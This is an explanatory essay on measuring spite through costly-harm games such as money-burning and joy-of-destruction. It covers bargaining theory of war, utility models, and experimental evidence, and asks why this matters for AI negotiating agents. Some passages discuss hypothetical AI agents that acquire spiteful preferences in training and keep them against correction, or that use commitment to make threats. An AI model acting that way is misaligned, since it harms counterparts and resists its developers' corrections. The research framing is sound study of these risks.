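# Measuring spite and destructive preferences with costly-harm games

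## Costly conflict and the question of hostile motives

A costly-harm game is an experiment in which a player can reduce someone else's payoff but gains nothing from doing so, and usually has to give up some money. Economists have run such games since 2001, mostly under the names "money-burning" and "joy-of-destruction", to find out whether people are ever spiteful, meaning that they want others to lose for its own sake. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have since become interested in spite too, because a spiteful agent may fight where a selfish one would settle.

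Harm on its own is weak evidence of spite. Suppose two companies can't agree on how to split a contract worth $1 million, so they go to court and spend $100,000 each on lawyers. Both would have been better off agreeing at the outset to whatever the judge eventually ordered and saving the legal fees. Either company may have wanted the other to lose, but two parties who care only about their own share can also end up in court, and a well-developed theory explains how.

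### Why fighting is a puzzle

The theory comes mostly from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars recur despite their costs. Leaders might be irrational, or they might enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon thought such causes important but set them aside to ask whether two rational sides, each bearing its own costs, could still end up fighting.

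Suppose sides A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs A cA and B cB. On average, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If neither side minds risk, A prefers any peaceful share above p − cA to a fight, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + cB. Because both costs are positive, there are always divisions between these two limits, and both sides prefer any of them to fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. With p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.1, as in the contract dispute, A's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

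The width of the range is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

Even if both sides expected to gain more from war than they would lose, there was still a deal that both should have preferred. That expectation is a common explanation of war, but it fails because it doesn't explain why they missed the deal.

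### Fighting without hostility

One answer is private information. Suppose A does not know whether a fight would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B can give in or fight. If A demands 0.6, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only when its cost is 0.4; otherwise B fights, and A gets 0.4. The average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65, so A does better with the larger demand, even though half the time it leads to a war A did not want. B can't prevent this by telling A that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high. On 18 July 1914, for example, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. When the Russian foreign minister warned three days later that Russia would not tolerate military measures, the warning had little effect on what German leaders believed.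 A costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, is more convincing, but it can itself cause the war.

Commitment problems can cause fighting even when both sides know everything. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In the numerical example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. A now holds off only if its share is above 0.55, and B holds off only if A's share is below 0.45, so no division satisfies both. Shifts in power have a similar effect. A declining side may attack now because it fears the terms its stronger rival will be able to impose later, and the rival cannot commit to moderation. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) worked out how large the shift must be. If war destroys a fifth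 of the prize and the sides are patient enough, the declining side attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Another possible cause of war is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. If one side must get everything, no available settlement falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and the side that would get nothing prefers to fight. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars, since the winner can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on other issues. Powell went further and argued that a deal both sides prefer exists even for a throne. Tossing a coin for it is worth 0.5 to each side, while fighting is worth 0.4. But whoever loses the toss has no reason to accept the result rather than fight. Powell therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which reduces the number of mechanisms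 from three to two.

All of these accounts assume that neither side places any value on the other's loss. B's costs matter to A only because they affect what B will accept. Fearon notes in passing that war is wasteful for both sides "unless states enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". Spite is a slightly different exception, because a spiteful state may hate fighting and still count the enemy's ruin as a gain that offsets part of its own costs.

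A spiteful fight and an unlucky one can look identical from outside, and even the length of the fight is a poor guide to motive. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, so private information does not explain much. Hatred could explain the fighting, but so could shifting power, which leads sides in Powell's models to fight even when they have full information and no hatred. The length of these wars therefore does not prove that the sides hated each other, though there may have been plenty of hatred.

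### A game with no selfish reason to harm

Costly-harm games test whether people will harm others when a selfish player would have no reason to. The economists Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. Two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. The game was meant to remove ordinary motives for harm. According to their description, which appears in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), a player who destroys money gains nothing material, punishes no wrongdoing and reduces no inequality.

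A simple game of this type illustrates the logic. Two players, A and B, each start with 10. Each may pay 1 to remove 5 from the other. They choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. The table lists A's result first.

| | B keeps | B pays to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **A pays to destroy** | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

The table shows each player's payoff, the money they take home. If B keeps, A gets 10 by keeping and 9 by destroying. If B destroys, A gets 5 by keeping and 4 by destroying. Keeping gives A 1 more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for B. If both players care only about money, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone) is for both to keep, which leaves each with 10.

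Utility, unlike payoff, measures how much a player wants an outcome once everything the player cares about counts, which can include what happens to the other person. Destroying costs 1 and removes 5 from the other player, so the destroyer pays 0.2 for each unit the other loses. A player who would give up more than 0.2 of their own money to see the other lose 1 gets more utility from destroying, again whatever the other does, so destroying is their dominant strategy. A player with weaker spite will keep, so a peaceful choice at this price does not show that the player is free of spite.

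Fearon's mechanisms do not apply to this game. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to guess what the other is like, so private information is irrelevant. Striking first gives no protection, unlike in the gunslingers' case, because a player who expects to lose 5 and destroys in return ends up with 4 instead of 5. There is also no prize to divide. Even so, destruction produces conflict by a standard definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, uses the word for any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the agents' goals partly overlap, whatever the motive. An outcome is off the frontier if someone could do better without anyone doing worse. Three of the four cells in the table are off it, because both players would prefer 10 each. So is a war that leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have.

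The players meet only once, so harm can't benefit them in a later round. In a repeated game, destruction can be an investment, because a player who spends 1 to answer an attack may save 5 by discouraging the next one. Fearon makes the same point about small nations that fight losing wars against large ones, as the Finns and the Chechens did against Moscow, to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Such behavior can look like spite but be sensible self-interest. Abbink and Sadrieh had their subjects play repeatedly, so readers have to consider reputation and retaliation when interpreting the results. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) reduced the game to a single round with equal endowments and a price for destroying, which is close to the game in the table.

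Even when a game removes the selfish reasons for destroying another player's earnings, people may do it for reasons other than spite. They may expect to be victims themselves and want to get even, or they may have misunderstood the instructions.

### Why the cause matters for AI agents

People are beginning to hand negotiations to AI agents, and some of those negotiations will fail. How the agents' developers should respond depends on why the negotiations fail.

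If private information causes the conflict, the natural remedy is disclosure, and AI systems may be able to disclose information in ways that people can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's scheme to very capable AI systems and suggests that they could let their counterparts inspect copies of them. If the cause is distrust, the remedy is a way to make promises binding. Clifton gives the example of two systems jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

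Disclosure and commitment are separate remedies, and having one without the other can do damage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI lowers the defender's expected utility. The harm would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Without that commitment, it cannot credibly stay silent, because it has an incentive to disclose the facts once it knows them. However, Clifton warns that greater ability to commit could embolden agents to make threats and carry them out, and that two agents might each commit to a demand the other has already ruled out.

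Neither remedy removes a preference for harm. If a spiteful agent discloses its utility function, the other side learns that the agent is spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, therefore proposes changes to training. One is to select agents by absolute score instead of rank, since an agent can improve its rank by lowering its rivals' scores. Another is to remove vengeful examples from the human data that a system learns to imitate. The paper focuses on preferences because an agent will generally try to preserve the ones it has, so a spiteful preference that forms in training may last.

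Developers can also mistake a lack of information for hostility. If an agent's deals keep breaking off only because it cannot tell what the other side would accept, training it to be less hostile achieves nothing and may even do harm. Macé and colleagues want agents to remain able to punish uncooperative behavior, and they see some risk, which they expect to be fairly small, that competitors will offer worse terms to an AI they believe to be less spiteful.

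The remedies also differ in who can apply them. A developer can change how its own agent is trained but usually not how the other side's agent is trained, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expresses doubt that interventions on agents' objectives will help much where self-interested actors develop their agents independently. Disclosure and commitment don't require control over the other side's preferences, but they do require infrastructure that both sides trust, and much of the work on that was still theoretical when the survey appeared in early 2025.

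## What counts as spite, and what only looks like it

Before developers can train spite out of an agent, or rule it out as the cause of a failed negotiation, they need a way to measure it. The simplest approach treats spite as a number. Write x for an agent's own payoff and y for the other player's. A linearly spiteful agent has the utility

u = x − s·y

where s is the spite weight. An agent with s = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative s is altruistic, because the other's gains add to its utility. An agent with s = 0.3 would give up as much as 30 cents to make the other lose a dollar.

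### Putting a price on harm

Suppose the agent can pay k to destroy one unit of the other player's money. This lowers the other player's payoff, y, by 1, which is worth s to the agent. The agent therefore destroys money when s is greater than k and doesn't when s is smaller, however rich the two players are. Each further unit destroyed is worth as much to the agent as the first, so an agent that destroys anything destroys as much as the rules allow.

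A single choice gives only a bound on a player's spite weight. Paying 1 to remove 5, as in the earlier game, shows a weight above 0.2, but it could be 0.21 or 3. When harm is free, any weight above zero is enough, so a player who destroys may care very little about the other's loss. A selfish player is indifferent when harm is free and might destroy out of boredom.

A menu of prices narrows the estimate of a player's spite weight, s. If a player destroys at prices of 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.4, s lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The menu also helps catch mistakes, since someone who destroys at 0.4 but not at 0.1 has no consistent spite weight and may have misread the instructions.

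### Spite toward some people and not others

Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, use a broader definition. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, meaning that it wants this for its own sake. An agent that punishes cheats only to deter cheating is not spiteful. A negotiator is not spiteful either if he tries to hurt the other side only because he wrongly believes that he gains whatever it loses, a common error in human bargaining. He would stop once he understood the situation.

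The definition covers three kinds of spite. Generalized spite is directed at anyone, vengefulness at those the agent thinks have wronged it or broken a norm, and group-specific spite at members of a particular group. In the formula, s can depend on who the other player is and what they have done. A vengeful agent might have s = 0 toward a stranger and s = 0.5 toward someone who has just cheated it.

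A one-shot game between anonymous strangers tests mainly for generalized spite, so it can miss other kinds. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to do others great harm is rare in people, but that vengefulness is ubiquitous and hostility toward outgroups is more widespread than generalized spite. A player who leaves a stranger's money alone may still be spiteful toward someone who cheats.

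The economist David Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, built a condition of this sort into the utility function. In the two-player case, player i's utility is

u = x + y·(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)

Here aᵢ is player i's own altruism, which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative for a spiteful player. The term aⱼ is player i's estimate of the other player's altruism, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that estimate matters. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to linear spite, with s = −aᵢ. With a higher λ, people treat others worse if they believe them to be spiteful. At λ = 0.45, the value Levine used, a mild altruist with a = 0.29 has a spite weight of −0.29 toward someone just like themselves. The same altruist has a spite weight of about 0.08 toward a very spiteful person with a = −0.9, and would pay a little to harm them.

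### Envy and the dislike of inequality

People may also destroy money because they dislike being poorer than someone else. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the standard formula for inequality aversion. For two players it is

u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much a player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and that β is no greater than α, so being behind is at least as bad as being ahead by the same amount.

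A player who is behind and destroys one unit at price k closes the gap by 1 − k. This is worthwhile if α(1 − k) > k, or equivalently if k < α/(1 + α). Fehr and Schmidt believe some people have an α as high as 4, and such a person would pay up to 80 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to someone richer. A player who is level or ahead never destroys, because destroying costs money and, at any price below 1, also widens the gap.

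Three choices show the difference. In each, the player can pay 1 to remove 5 from the other. The player's own payoff comes first.

| Player's position | Keep | Destroy | Linear spite | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10, 10 | 9, 5 | Destroys if s > 0.2 | Keeps |
| Behind | 10, 20 | 9, 15 | Destroys if s > 0.2 | Destroys if α > 0.25 |
| Ahead | 20, 10 | 19, 5 | Destroys if s > 0.2 | Keeps |

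A spiteful player makes the same choice in every row. An inequality-averse player who is behind gets a utility of 10 − 10α from keeping and 9 − 6α from destroying. Destroying means giving up 1 to close the gap by 4, so the player prefers it if α is above 0.25. An inequality-averse player who is ahead gets 20 − 10β from keeping and 19 − 14β from destroying, and so always prefers to keep.

Harm to a richer person is therefore poor evidence of spite. In their later survey *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (2006), Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which 23 percent of subjects reduced the payoff of a better-off opponent. Fehr and Schmidt call this behavior spiteful, but people who merely hated being behind would have done the same. The evidence for spite would be stronger if the subjects had also harmed people no richer than themselves.

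Joy-of-destruction games start the players off equal for this reason, but when both choose at once, equal endowments rule out inequality aversion as a motive only for players who expect the other not to destroy. Suppose each has 10 and can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's. If A expects B to destroy, A can keep and end up with 5 against B's 9, or destroy and leave both with 4. An inequality-averse A with α above 0.25 prefers the equal outcome.

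Fehr and Schmidt also left out people with a negative β, who enjoy being ahead, though they wrote that such people "clearly exist". The omission was reasonable because these people have almost no effect on outcomes in the bargaining, market and cooperation games that the model was meant to explain. In a costly-harm game, though, they may be the ones who destroy other players' payoffs.

### Wanting to come out ahead

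A rival likes money and also likes to have more of it than the other player:

u = x + c(x − y)

The weight c measures how much the lead matters. Multiplying out gives (1 + c)x − c·y, and dividing by 1 + c, which changes none of the agent's choices, gives

u = x − [c/(1 + c)]·y

This is linear spite with s = c/(1 + c). A rival with c = 0.25 makes the same choices as a spiteful agent with s = 0.2, and a rival with c = 1 makes the same choices as one with s = 0.5. No menu of two-person payoffs, however long, can distinguish the rival from the spiteful agent at these weights. The difference might appear in a larger group, where a rival could ignore people they don't compare themselves with.

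Prices above 1 are an exception. A rival will pay at most c/(1 + c) to destroy 1, which is below 1 however large c is, so a rival would never pay 2 to destroy 1 and lose ground to the other player. Inequality aversion can't explain that choice either. A player who is behind will pay at most α/(1 + α), which is also below 1, and a player who is ahead always does better by keeping the money. If the player understood the game and had no strategic reason to destroy, the remaining explanation is a wish to see the other lose. Few experiments are likely to find many such people, but a designer can rule out rivalry by including a price above 1.

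Other kinds of concern for relative standing lead to different choices. A player who cares a lot about winning, but not about the margin, would destroy only in the table's level case, where destroying turns a tie into a win. In a 1991 model by Gary Bolton, which Fehr and Schmidt describe in their survey, people care about the ratio of their payoff to the other player's, but only when they are behind, so they would destroy only then, like Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse player.

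Bolton and Axel Ockenfels later assumed that people compare themselves with the group average and would ideally have an equal share of the total. In groups of three or more, this can lead someone to harm a person poorer than themselves. Suppose three people have 10, 5 and 30. The one with 10 is below the average of 15, and destroying the poorest person's 5 would raise their share of the total from 22 percent to 25 percent. They might pay to do it, which would look like gratuitous cruelty, but their aim would be to get closer to an equal share. An inequality-averse player of Fehr and Schmidt's type would leave the poorest person alone.

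### Rejecting a low offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, yet responders often reject low ones.

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8, a price of $0.25 per dollar of harm. A linearly spiteful responder rejects the offer if s is above 0.25. An inequality-averse responder rejects it if α is above one third, since accepting is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth 0. Anger at the proposer could also explain the rejection.

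A variant of the game can at least separate spite from concern about shares. If rejection cuts both payoffs to a tenth instead of to zero, the responder's share is 20 percent either way. Someone who cares only about money and shares will accept because accepting pays more, but a responder with s above 0.25 will still reject.

Responders do not seem to reject offers because they mistake a single meeting for a long relationship. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, the same responders played with and without the chance to build a reputation. Slightly more than 80 percent held out for better offers when they had that chance, and they adjusted almost as soon as the conditions changed.

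Intentions matter. Sally Blount compared offers that a proposer had chosen with offers from a random device. Fehr and Schmidt report that some responders rejected unequal offers even from the device, when they had nobody to blame, but that responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. Kagel and Wolfe changed the game so that rejecting an offer triggered a payment to a third person, which could leave more inequality than accepting it. The size of that payment had no significant effect on how often people rejected offers. Julio Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, takes this as evidence against inequality aversion. He proposes that most people are mildly altruistic, expect the same of others, and enjoy harming anyone who falls short.

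On that account, many rejections are spiteful by Macé and colleagues' definition, but the spite is vengeful. These rejections provide little evidence of how the responder would treat someone who had done nothing to them.

Levine tested whether an unconditional spite weight could explain behavior in the ultimatum game and found that it could not. He pooled the last of ten rounds from experiments in four countries and grouped proposers by how much of the $10 they demanded for themselves. About 28 percent demanded $5, 52 percent $6 and 20 percent $7. Responders accepted the $7 demand 65 percent of the time. This rate requires the middle group to be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the $3 that a $7 demand would leave them, which implies a spite weight of 3/7. But allowing for the risk of rejection, proposers that spiteful would value a $7 demand at 3.71 and a $6 demand at only 3.43,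 so they should have demanded $7 rather than the $6 they did demand.

The model fits with λ at 0.45. The spiteful fifth of the population has a = −0.9, and the middle group has a = −0.22. The remaining 28 percent are altruists with a = 0.29, a value Levine took from another game because he could not determine it from the ultimatum data. Toward a stranger of average type, the spite weights are about 0.69 for the spiteful fifth and 0.22 for the middle group.

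If that were right, 72 percent of people would pay to hurt a stranger. Rotemberg objects that there would be far more vandalism. He says the two spiteful groups would pay more than 95 and 25 cents for each dollar of harm. This overstates the case, because Levine's formula never gives the most spiteful group a weight above 0.9. His experimental evidence is better. Charness and Rabin found that 73 percent of their subjects would give up 100 units so that another person gained 400, which even Levine's altruists would refuse to do. Almost all of their subjects also preferred 20 for themselves and 80 for someone else to nothing for both, whereas Levine's spiteful fifth would choose nothing for both.

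Levine's estimates probably include a good deal of anger about the offers themselves, which can enter his model only as a reaction to the proposer's character. A one-shot costly-harm game avoids this problem because nobody makes an offer first.

### Raising a rival's price at auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the item is worth 50 to A, who knows B will bid 100. If A bids 90 instead of 50, A still loses, but B pays 40 more, at no cost to A.

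Because the harm is free, even the smallest spite weight would explain the overbid, and a selfish A would be indifferent between the two bids. If A is unsure of B's value, overbidding can lose A money. Suppose the item is worth 100 to B with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1, and B bids that value. If A bids 90, there is a one-in-ten chance that A wins, pays 70 for something worth 50 to A, and deprives B of a purchase that would have earned B 20. On average A loses 2 and B loses 38, so the price of harm is about 0.05. Overbidding at these odds shows that s is above 0.05, provided that A understands the auction and has no other reason to bid high.

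A might push up the price B pays to drain B's budget before the next item comes up, or because A is a friend of the seller, who receives the extra money. Laboratory games have a milder version of the second problem, because the money that players destroy goes back to the experimenter. Levine assumed that subjects place no value on the experimenter's money. He also suggested controlling for this by giving all the unpaid money to one subject who takes no other part in the game.

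### Spite in biology

Biologists use the word "spite" for behavior that reduces the reproductive success of both the actor and the recipient, whatever the actor's motives. W. D. Hamilton showed how natural selection could favor such behavior. In his rule, a trait spreads if r·b is greater than c, where c is the reproductive success the actor loses, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related compared with the population average. Harm makes b negative. If the recipient is less related to the actor than average, r is also negative, so r·b is positive. With r = −0.1, an act that leaves the actor with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 20 fewer can spread, because r·b is 2 and c is 1.

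This is the price rule with −r in place of s. The actor loses 0.05 for each unit of harm, which is less than −r, which is 0.1. In the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, some larvae develop early into soldiers that kill less closely related larvae and die without reproducing. Explaining this behavior doesn't require assuming that the larvae want their victims to suffer.

In Wilsonian spite, named after E. O. Wilson, the actor harms one animal and thereby helps another that is closely related to the actor. Even if a person did this deliberately, it would not be spite in Macé and colleagues' sense, because the harm would only be a means of helping a relative.

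### The Social Value Orientation slider

Psychologists have their own measure of how people weigh others' payoffs, which they call Social Value Orientation. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a version with six main questions. Each offers a range of ways to allocate points between oneself and another person, and the respondent picks a position along the range. The researcher averages the points the respondent keeps and the points the other person gets, subtracts 50 from each average, and computes an angle:

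angle = arctan[(other's average − 50)/(own average − 50)]

A person who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39 degrees. A competitor, who always chooses the largest lead over the other person, averages 90 points for themselves and about 38 for the other, and scores −16.26. A purely selfish person can score anywhere from −7.82 to 7.82, because one question fixes their own payoff, leaving them indifferent between the answers. Murphy and colleagues set the boundary for competitors at −12.04 degrees, halfway between −7.82 and −16.26.

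Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Wherefore art thou competitors?* that only two of the six questions can separate a competitive person from a selfish one. On the other four, both prefer the same allocation. In one of the two, the respondent gets 85 points regardless and chooses how many the other person gets, from 85 down to 15, so the respondent can harm the other person without giving up any points. In the second, the options range from 100 points for the respondent and 50 for the other person to 85 and 15. Choosing the competitive end means giving up 15 points to remove 35, or about 0.43 points for each point removed.

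An agent with a spite weight of 0.3 would therefore take the free harm, refuse to pay for more, and score −7.82. The slider would classify it as an individualist, although it would pay 30 cents to destroy a dollar. A linearly spiteful agent needs a weight above 0.43 to count as a competitor. Rivalry is a plausible explanation for such a score, since a rival with c above 0.75 answers the same way. Inequality aversion is not, because the respondent starts level or ahead in both questions.

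Liu and colleagues analyzed answers from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. The slider classified 2.7 percent of them as competitors. An older test, the Triple Dominance Measure, found 13.7 percent among those it could classify. It consists of nine choices among three fixed options, such as 480 points each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how few slider questions offer a distinct competitive option. Another reason may be that the older test requires a smaller sacrifice for each point of harm. Choosing the third option over the second means giving up 60 points to remove 200, or 0.3 points for each point removed. An agent with s = 0.35 would therefore count as a competitor on the older test but an individualist on the slider.

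Neither percentage is a firm estimate of how many people are spiteful. The slider classified only 213 participants in all as competitors, and 780 participants gave slider responses too inconsistent to pass a check for logical order. Liu and colleagues got similar results in their main comparisons when they excluded the inconsistent respondents. It is also unclear how stable the competitive label is. When Murphy and colleagues retested 46 people after a week, the two sets of angles correlated very highly (0.915), but only two people had scored as competitors the first time, and only one of them did so again.

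Language models can take the test too, but their results are less stable. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models' average scores all fell between about 8 and 37 degrees, far from the competitive range. However, the scores shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked a model to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it made its own choices and as prosocial when it predicted a participant's. The scores also showed no overall relation to how the models played a separate game about sharing a growing pot of money. A single slider score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is spiteful, since a spite weight should not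 depend on the order of the options.

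## Burning money when incomes are unequal

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the original money-burning experiment, in which players with unequal incomes could pay to destroy one another's money. Zizzo and Oswald ran it at Warwick University in July 1998 with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Large screens separated the players, who knew one another only by number.

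The players first built up their incomes by betting. In each of ten rounds, a player received 100 doblons, an experimental currency worth 0.6 pence each, and could bet any part of them. The player had a one-in-three chance of winning twice the stake, and otherwise lost it. Such bets break even on average, but over ten rounds they made the players' incomes unequal.

Zizzo and Oswald widened the gap by favoring two players in each group. Players 1 and 2 received 130 doblons a round instead of 100, and a gift of 500 more when the betting ended. They were chosen because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew it. When the burning began, the advantaged players had about £11 each on average and the disadvantaged players about £6.

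Each player then saw a grid showing what everyone had earned and how much of it the experimenters had handed out. Each player's total had a cell next to it for entering how many doblons to "eliminate" (the instructions avoided the word "burn"). Players could preview the effect of an entry, and some spent a long time trying out combinations. Each doblon destroyed cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. At a price of 0.1, for example, destroying £6 of someone's money cost 60 pence. All four players decided once, at the same time, and all four decisions took effect.

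Overall, 62.5 percent of players burned someone's money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. The share of players who burned had no clear relation to the price. A price of 0.25 didn't put most people off, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected it to. The amount burned did fall at the highest price, to an average of 525 doblons per player, compared with 940 at the three lower prices.

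Confusion explains little of the burning. When Zizzo and Oswald excluded ten people whose questionnaires suggested they had misunderstood, the share of burners stayed at 62 percent. In about half the sessions, the researchers also explained aloud that nobody could gain money by burning someone else's. Somewhat fewer people burned in those sessions, but they destroyed more.

Most burners took at least as much from the richest of the other three players as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the poorest. This pattern, which Zizzo and Oswald call rank egalitarianism, fitted 71 percent of the richer burners and 81 percent of the poorer ones.

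Disadvantaged players burned more in response to gifts than to betting winnings, while advantaged players appeared to do the opposite. In a regression, the disadvantaged burned about 1.02 doblons for each extra doblon their target had received as a gift, but only 0.65 for each doblon from betting. The advantaged burned 0.42 for gifts and 0.82 for betting, although the estimate for gifts was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. About 15 percent of advantaged burners burned at least as much from the disadvantaged as from their fellow advantaged player. One advantaged player said "I fried them first (1000 each!)" because the others were bound to attack someone who had received a gift and also won the most.

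### Why burning does not prove spite

A linearly spiteful player with a spite weight above 0.25 would have burned all of the other players' money at every price in this experiment. Few people can have behaved like that. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000), the average burner destroyed 1,282 doblons. The other three players held a total of roughly 4,200, so burners on average left more than two thirds of the money intact.

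Other motives explain selective burning at least as well as spite does. A disadvantaged player would burn advantaged players' money if they hated being £5 behind, or if they had no objection to other people's wealth but thought nobody deserved £5 for their surname. The experiment could hardly separate these two motives, because the rich players were nearly always the ones who had received the gifts. Advantaged players had a different reason to burn money, which was to retaliate in advance against people who would probably burn theirs.

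Expecting an attack also lowered the real price of burning. Balances could not fall below zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free, whatever the official price. This might help explain why the price mattered so little. More than a quarter of the players would have finished below zero without this floor. Zizzo and Oswald found that burners were no more likely to go bankrupt than other players, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it depends more on what players expected than on what happened.

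### Carrying out only one player's choices

Zizzo (2003), in *Money burning and rank egalitarianism with random dictators*, reports a version in which all the players chose whom to burn, but the computer carried out the choices of only one, picked at random. A player whose choices counted could not be burned by anyone else. Players therefore did not need to guess what the others would do, and they could not burn for free on the expectation that others would bankrupt them anyway.

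Almost half of the players still burned money, and 75 percent of the burners were rank egalitarian. Zizzo's earlier working paper appears to describe the same experiment, conducted in Oxford with 72 people, but reports a rank-egalitarian share of 82 percent.

The missing threat of retaliation may not explain the fall from 62.5 percent to just under half, because the two experiments also differed in their location, instructions and mix of prices. Celse (2021) attributes the fall to the missing threat in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, but when Zizzo compared only the sessions with a price of 0.25, he found no significant difference in how many people burned or in how much the burners destroyed. Choosing one player at random also doesn't remove every thought of revenge. A player who believes that someone has chosen to burn them may want to punish the attempt, even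 though the attempt and the punishment can never both take effect.

The rank pattern is good evidence that burners cared how money was divided among the others. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, burners don't care whether a burned doblon came from the richest player or the poorest, because their own share of the total is the same. The pattern is much weaker evidence against spite, because someone who burns everybody to zero also takes the most from the richest and so counts as rank egalitarian. Even random burning tends to take more from the rich, since they have more to lose. Zizzo checked this by simulating players who burned a random fraction of each person's money. The correlation between wealth rank and losses was 0.28 in the simulation and 0.65 in the experiment, so burners seem to have targeted the rich.

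Dislike of being behind can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the advantaged should have burned money less often than the disadvantaged, because the richest player in a group has nobody to catch up with and must usually have been one of the advantaged. In the random-dictator experiment, the rates were similar, with 47 percent of the advantaged and 49 percent of the disadvantaged burning money.

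A third experiment in Zizzo's working paper provides a sharper test of unconditional spite. For a flat fee of 10 percent of their own money, players could destroy as much as they liked and move money between players. Further harm is free once the fee is paid, so a spiteful player should leave everyone else with nothing. In the sessions where players couldn't steal for themselves, only 2 of the 32 people who made any changes did that. Some gave money to other players, which spite cannot explain. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) likewise found that people paid to raise some incomes as well as to cut others, and that inequality strongly influenced how often and how much they did so.

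### Did the victim deserve the money?

In half the sessions of the flat-fee experiment, Zizzo replaced the alphabetical gifts with prizes for whoever had earned the most from betting. Combined burning, stealing and redistribution were lower with prizes than with gifts. The difference was largest among advantaged players who were able to steal. Gift recipients in this group left £5.12 unstolen on average, while prize-winners left £12.53. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that the gift recipients expected others to attack their undeserved gains and acted to protect themselves. If so, undeserved income leads to harm both by angering the people who missed out and by making the people who benefited expect an attack.

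In *Is increasing inequality harmful?*, Dietmar Fehr (2017), who is not the Fehr of Fehr and Schmidt, tested whether people burn more money whenever inequality grows or only when it grows unfairly. Participants worked at a task in which higher earnings usually reflected more effort, and he varied how fair and how transparent that link was. Greater inequality alone did not increase burning. Burning rose substantially only when the larger gaps could have come from morally questionable behavior. People burned money mostly to reduce inequality, and unfairness had more effect on how much they burned than on whose money they burned.

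The possibility of cheating was enough to produce this result, even without proof that a particular person had cheated, because players could no longer be sure that effort explained the income gap. A spite weight that is the same toward everyone cannot account for this, since it makes destroying another player's money equally valuable however that player got it.

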